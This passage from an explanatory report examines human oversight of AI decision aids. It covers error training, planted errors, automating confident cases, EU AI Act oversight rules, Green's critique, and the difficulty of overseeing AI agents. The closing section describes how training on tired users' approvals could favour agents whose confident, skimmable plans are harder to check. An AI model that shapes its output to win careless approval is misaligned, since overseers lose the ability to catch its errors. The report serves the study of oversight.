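Training can let operators experience machine errors instead of only warning them that errors happen. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had seen the aid fail later looked up more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it.

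Practice can also make people rely on a system less without making them better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. He, Bharos and Gadiraju found this in an experiment with 234 people, some of whom looked for an AI system's weaknesses before using it. The researchers suspect that seeing the weaknesses so early gave people a bad first impression. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of their first ten images to avoid this effect, because earlier studies had found that people who see an AI fail at the start follow it less.

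Teaching the radiologist where the pneumonia software makes errors would probably be more useful than showing her that it makes them. She could read 20 scans with the portable machine's marker and 20 without it, and learn the diagnosis after each. If the software's errors were concentrated on the marked scans, she would know which flags to question and could keep accepting the others. She would have to repeat the exercise after every software update, and it would not prepare her for failures that nobody has discovered yet.

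Employers can also plant known errors in everyday work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose this as a way to find out when an operator has stopped checking properly, so that she can take a break or get more training. Planted errors would also make checking feel more worthwhile. If the software is wrong on 20 scans in 1,000 and the hospital plants another 20 errors, the radiologist will have 40 errors to find instead of 20. However, she would spend some of her time on scans that help no patient, and the hospital would have to keep planted errors out of real patients' records.

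Planting a small number of errors to test an operator gives only a rough estimate of that person's detection rate. For a radiologist who catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Operators might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

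### Questions that challenge acceptance

Software can also prompt the operator to justify accepting its output. For high-stakes decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The operator gets the question after seeing the output, when about to agree with it. The radiologist might be asked whether last year's scan shows the same shadow, which she can answer only by opening that scan.

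Prompts have less evidence behind them than the other measures. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. People spotted more of the flawed statements when an AI turned its analysis into a question than when it explained the flaw. This shows that questions can help people reason, but the AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether questions help people catch a machine's mistakes.

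Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to depart from an algorithm only because of information it lacked, which gave them a more specific test to apply. Any prompt will probably become less effective if it appears too often, because a radiologist who has to answer the same question on 120 scans a day will soon start giving a standard reply.

### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

If people don't improve on an AI's most confident answers, an organisation can stop asking them to check those answers. To find out where this was true, Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage of their fact-checking experiment, with 1,501 people, to compare how often the AI would be right by itself with how often people were right after seeing its probability. These are their estimates for the three levels of the simple display.

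| Probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | People who see the probability right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure and made its answers worse when it was fairly confident. In general, if x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the share of statements people get right after seeing x, the organisation should let the AI decide whenever

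max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

The left side is the AI's chance of being right, since it answers "true" if x is above one half and "false" otherwise. Under the rule for these participants, the AI judged every statement with a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried this division along with four other arrangements. Accuracy was 74.9% with the division, against 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help and 73.3% for the AI alone. Averaged over all statements, the division also cut the time people spent on each from about 45 seconds to about 20.

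Once the cases were divided between people and the AI, showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made little difference, since accuracy without it was 74.7%. The researchers calculated that an ideal formula combining each person's assessment with the AI's would reach 75.3%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from giving each case to whichever side judged it better. The chest X-ray results suggested the same arrangement for radiologists, but that study's researchers did not test it in a second stage.

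The main objection is that nobody then checks the automated cases. Suppose the hospital lets the overconfident software from the calibration table decide every scan on which it displays 95%. The hospital will expect 10 errors in 200 scans and get 50. The infection score of more than 99.99%, which came from a laboratory's change of units, would also go unchecked. Confidence is a poor guide to which cases are safe to automate when the same fault causes both the error and the high confidence.

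Agarwal and colleagues note that the designer can recalibrate the AI as conditions slowly change, but this requires cases where someone knows the correct answer. A hospital that automates the confident cases will stop collecting such cases unless it makes an effort to. It could send a random 50 of every 1,000 automated scans to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. With the overconfident software, she would find about 12 errors instead of the expected two or three, and the hospital would know something was wrong. A check of this size could easily miss a fault that affects one patient in 1,000.

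The rule counts wrongly accepting a statement and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad, but some errors do more harm than others. A missed cancer, for example, is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. A hospital could account for this by sending more of the "no cancer" outputs to people. In some fields, the public or the law may require that a person decides. Without automation, the best arrangement in this experiment was to show people the AI's probability, in either the exact or the simple form.

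### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, such as a tool that helps an army's analysts label satellite images.

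Article 13 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to supply instructions that describe its accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances in which using it could be risky. They must also make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its outputs. An operator could learn from good instructions that a product had been tested only on adults.

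Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to deliver a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard its output or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

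As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. As a medical device, the pneumonia software would probably fall under the later date.

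The rules for the listed uses were originally due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

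*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for requiring providers to make operators aware of the bias while doing too little about design and working conditions, which also cause it. The experiments support this criticism. A provider could try to meet the requirement with a general warning like the one that failed to reduce errors in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. The provider also can't control whether a hospital gives its radiologist 60 scans or 120.

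### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them rely on people for oversight that people do badly. If operators can't reliably catch errors, the requirement protects nobody, but it lets an agency present a faulty algorithm as safe because a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of those who chose the algorithm.

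Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The child-welfare hotline would have to test in advance how many wrong scores its staff catch.

The hotline is also the best argument against dismissing oversight altogether. Its staff were experienced and could look up the original records, and they overrode many of the mistaken scores. Green's proposal would require an agency to show that its own operators have similar advantages, whereas Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

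### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is harder to oversee than a system that gives a single output. It carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user then has to follow a long plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Users get tired of the requests and approve them without looking closely.

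If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes one minute, its user spends more than three hours a day checking. One of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list is to let the agent act freely within set limits and ask only about consequential steps. If this cut the requests to 20 a day, checking would take 20 minutes. As with automated scans, nobody would look at the other 180 steps, so the limits have to be right.

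Their deeper worry is that people who only approve an agent's work will lose their skills. They therefore recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and separate reviewers who gain nothing from approving. This position paper proposes these measures without testing them on agents, though some are based on research into older kinds of automation.

There is still little evidence about agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. A programmer who has supervised an agent for six hours may respond to a forced delay or a warning quite differently from someone who spends 15 minutes classifying invented tissue samples.

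Careless approval could also change the agents, because developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident, simplified plans. The next version would then be harder to oversee, even if no developer intended it. To prevent this, developers would have to check a sample of approved actions against what the agent did before treating the approvals as a sign of good work.
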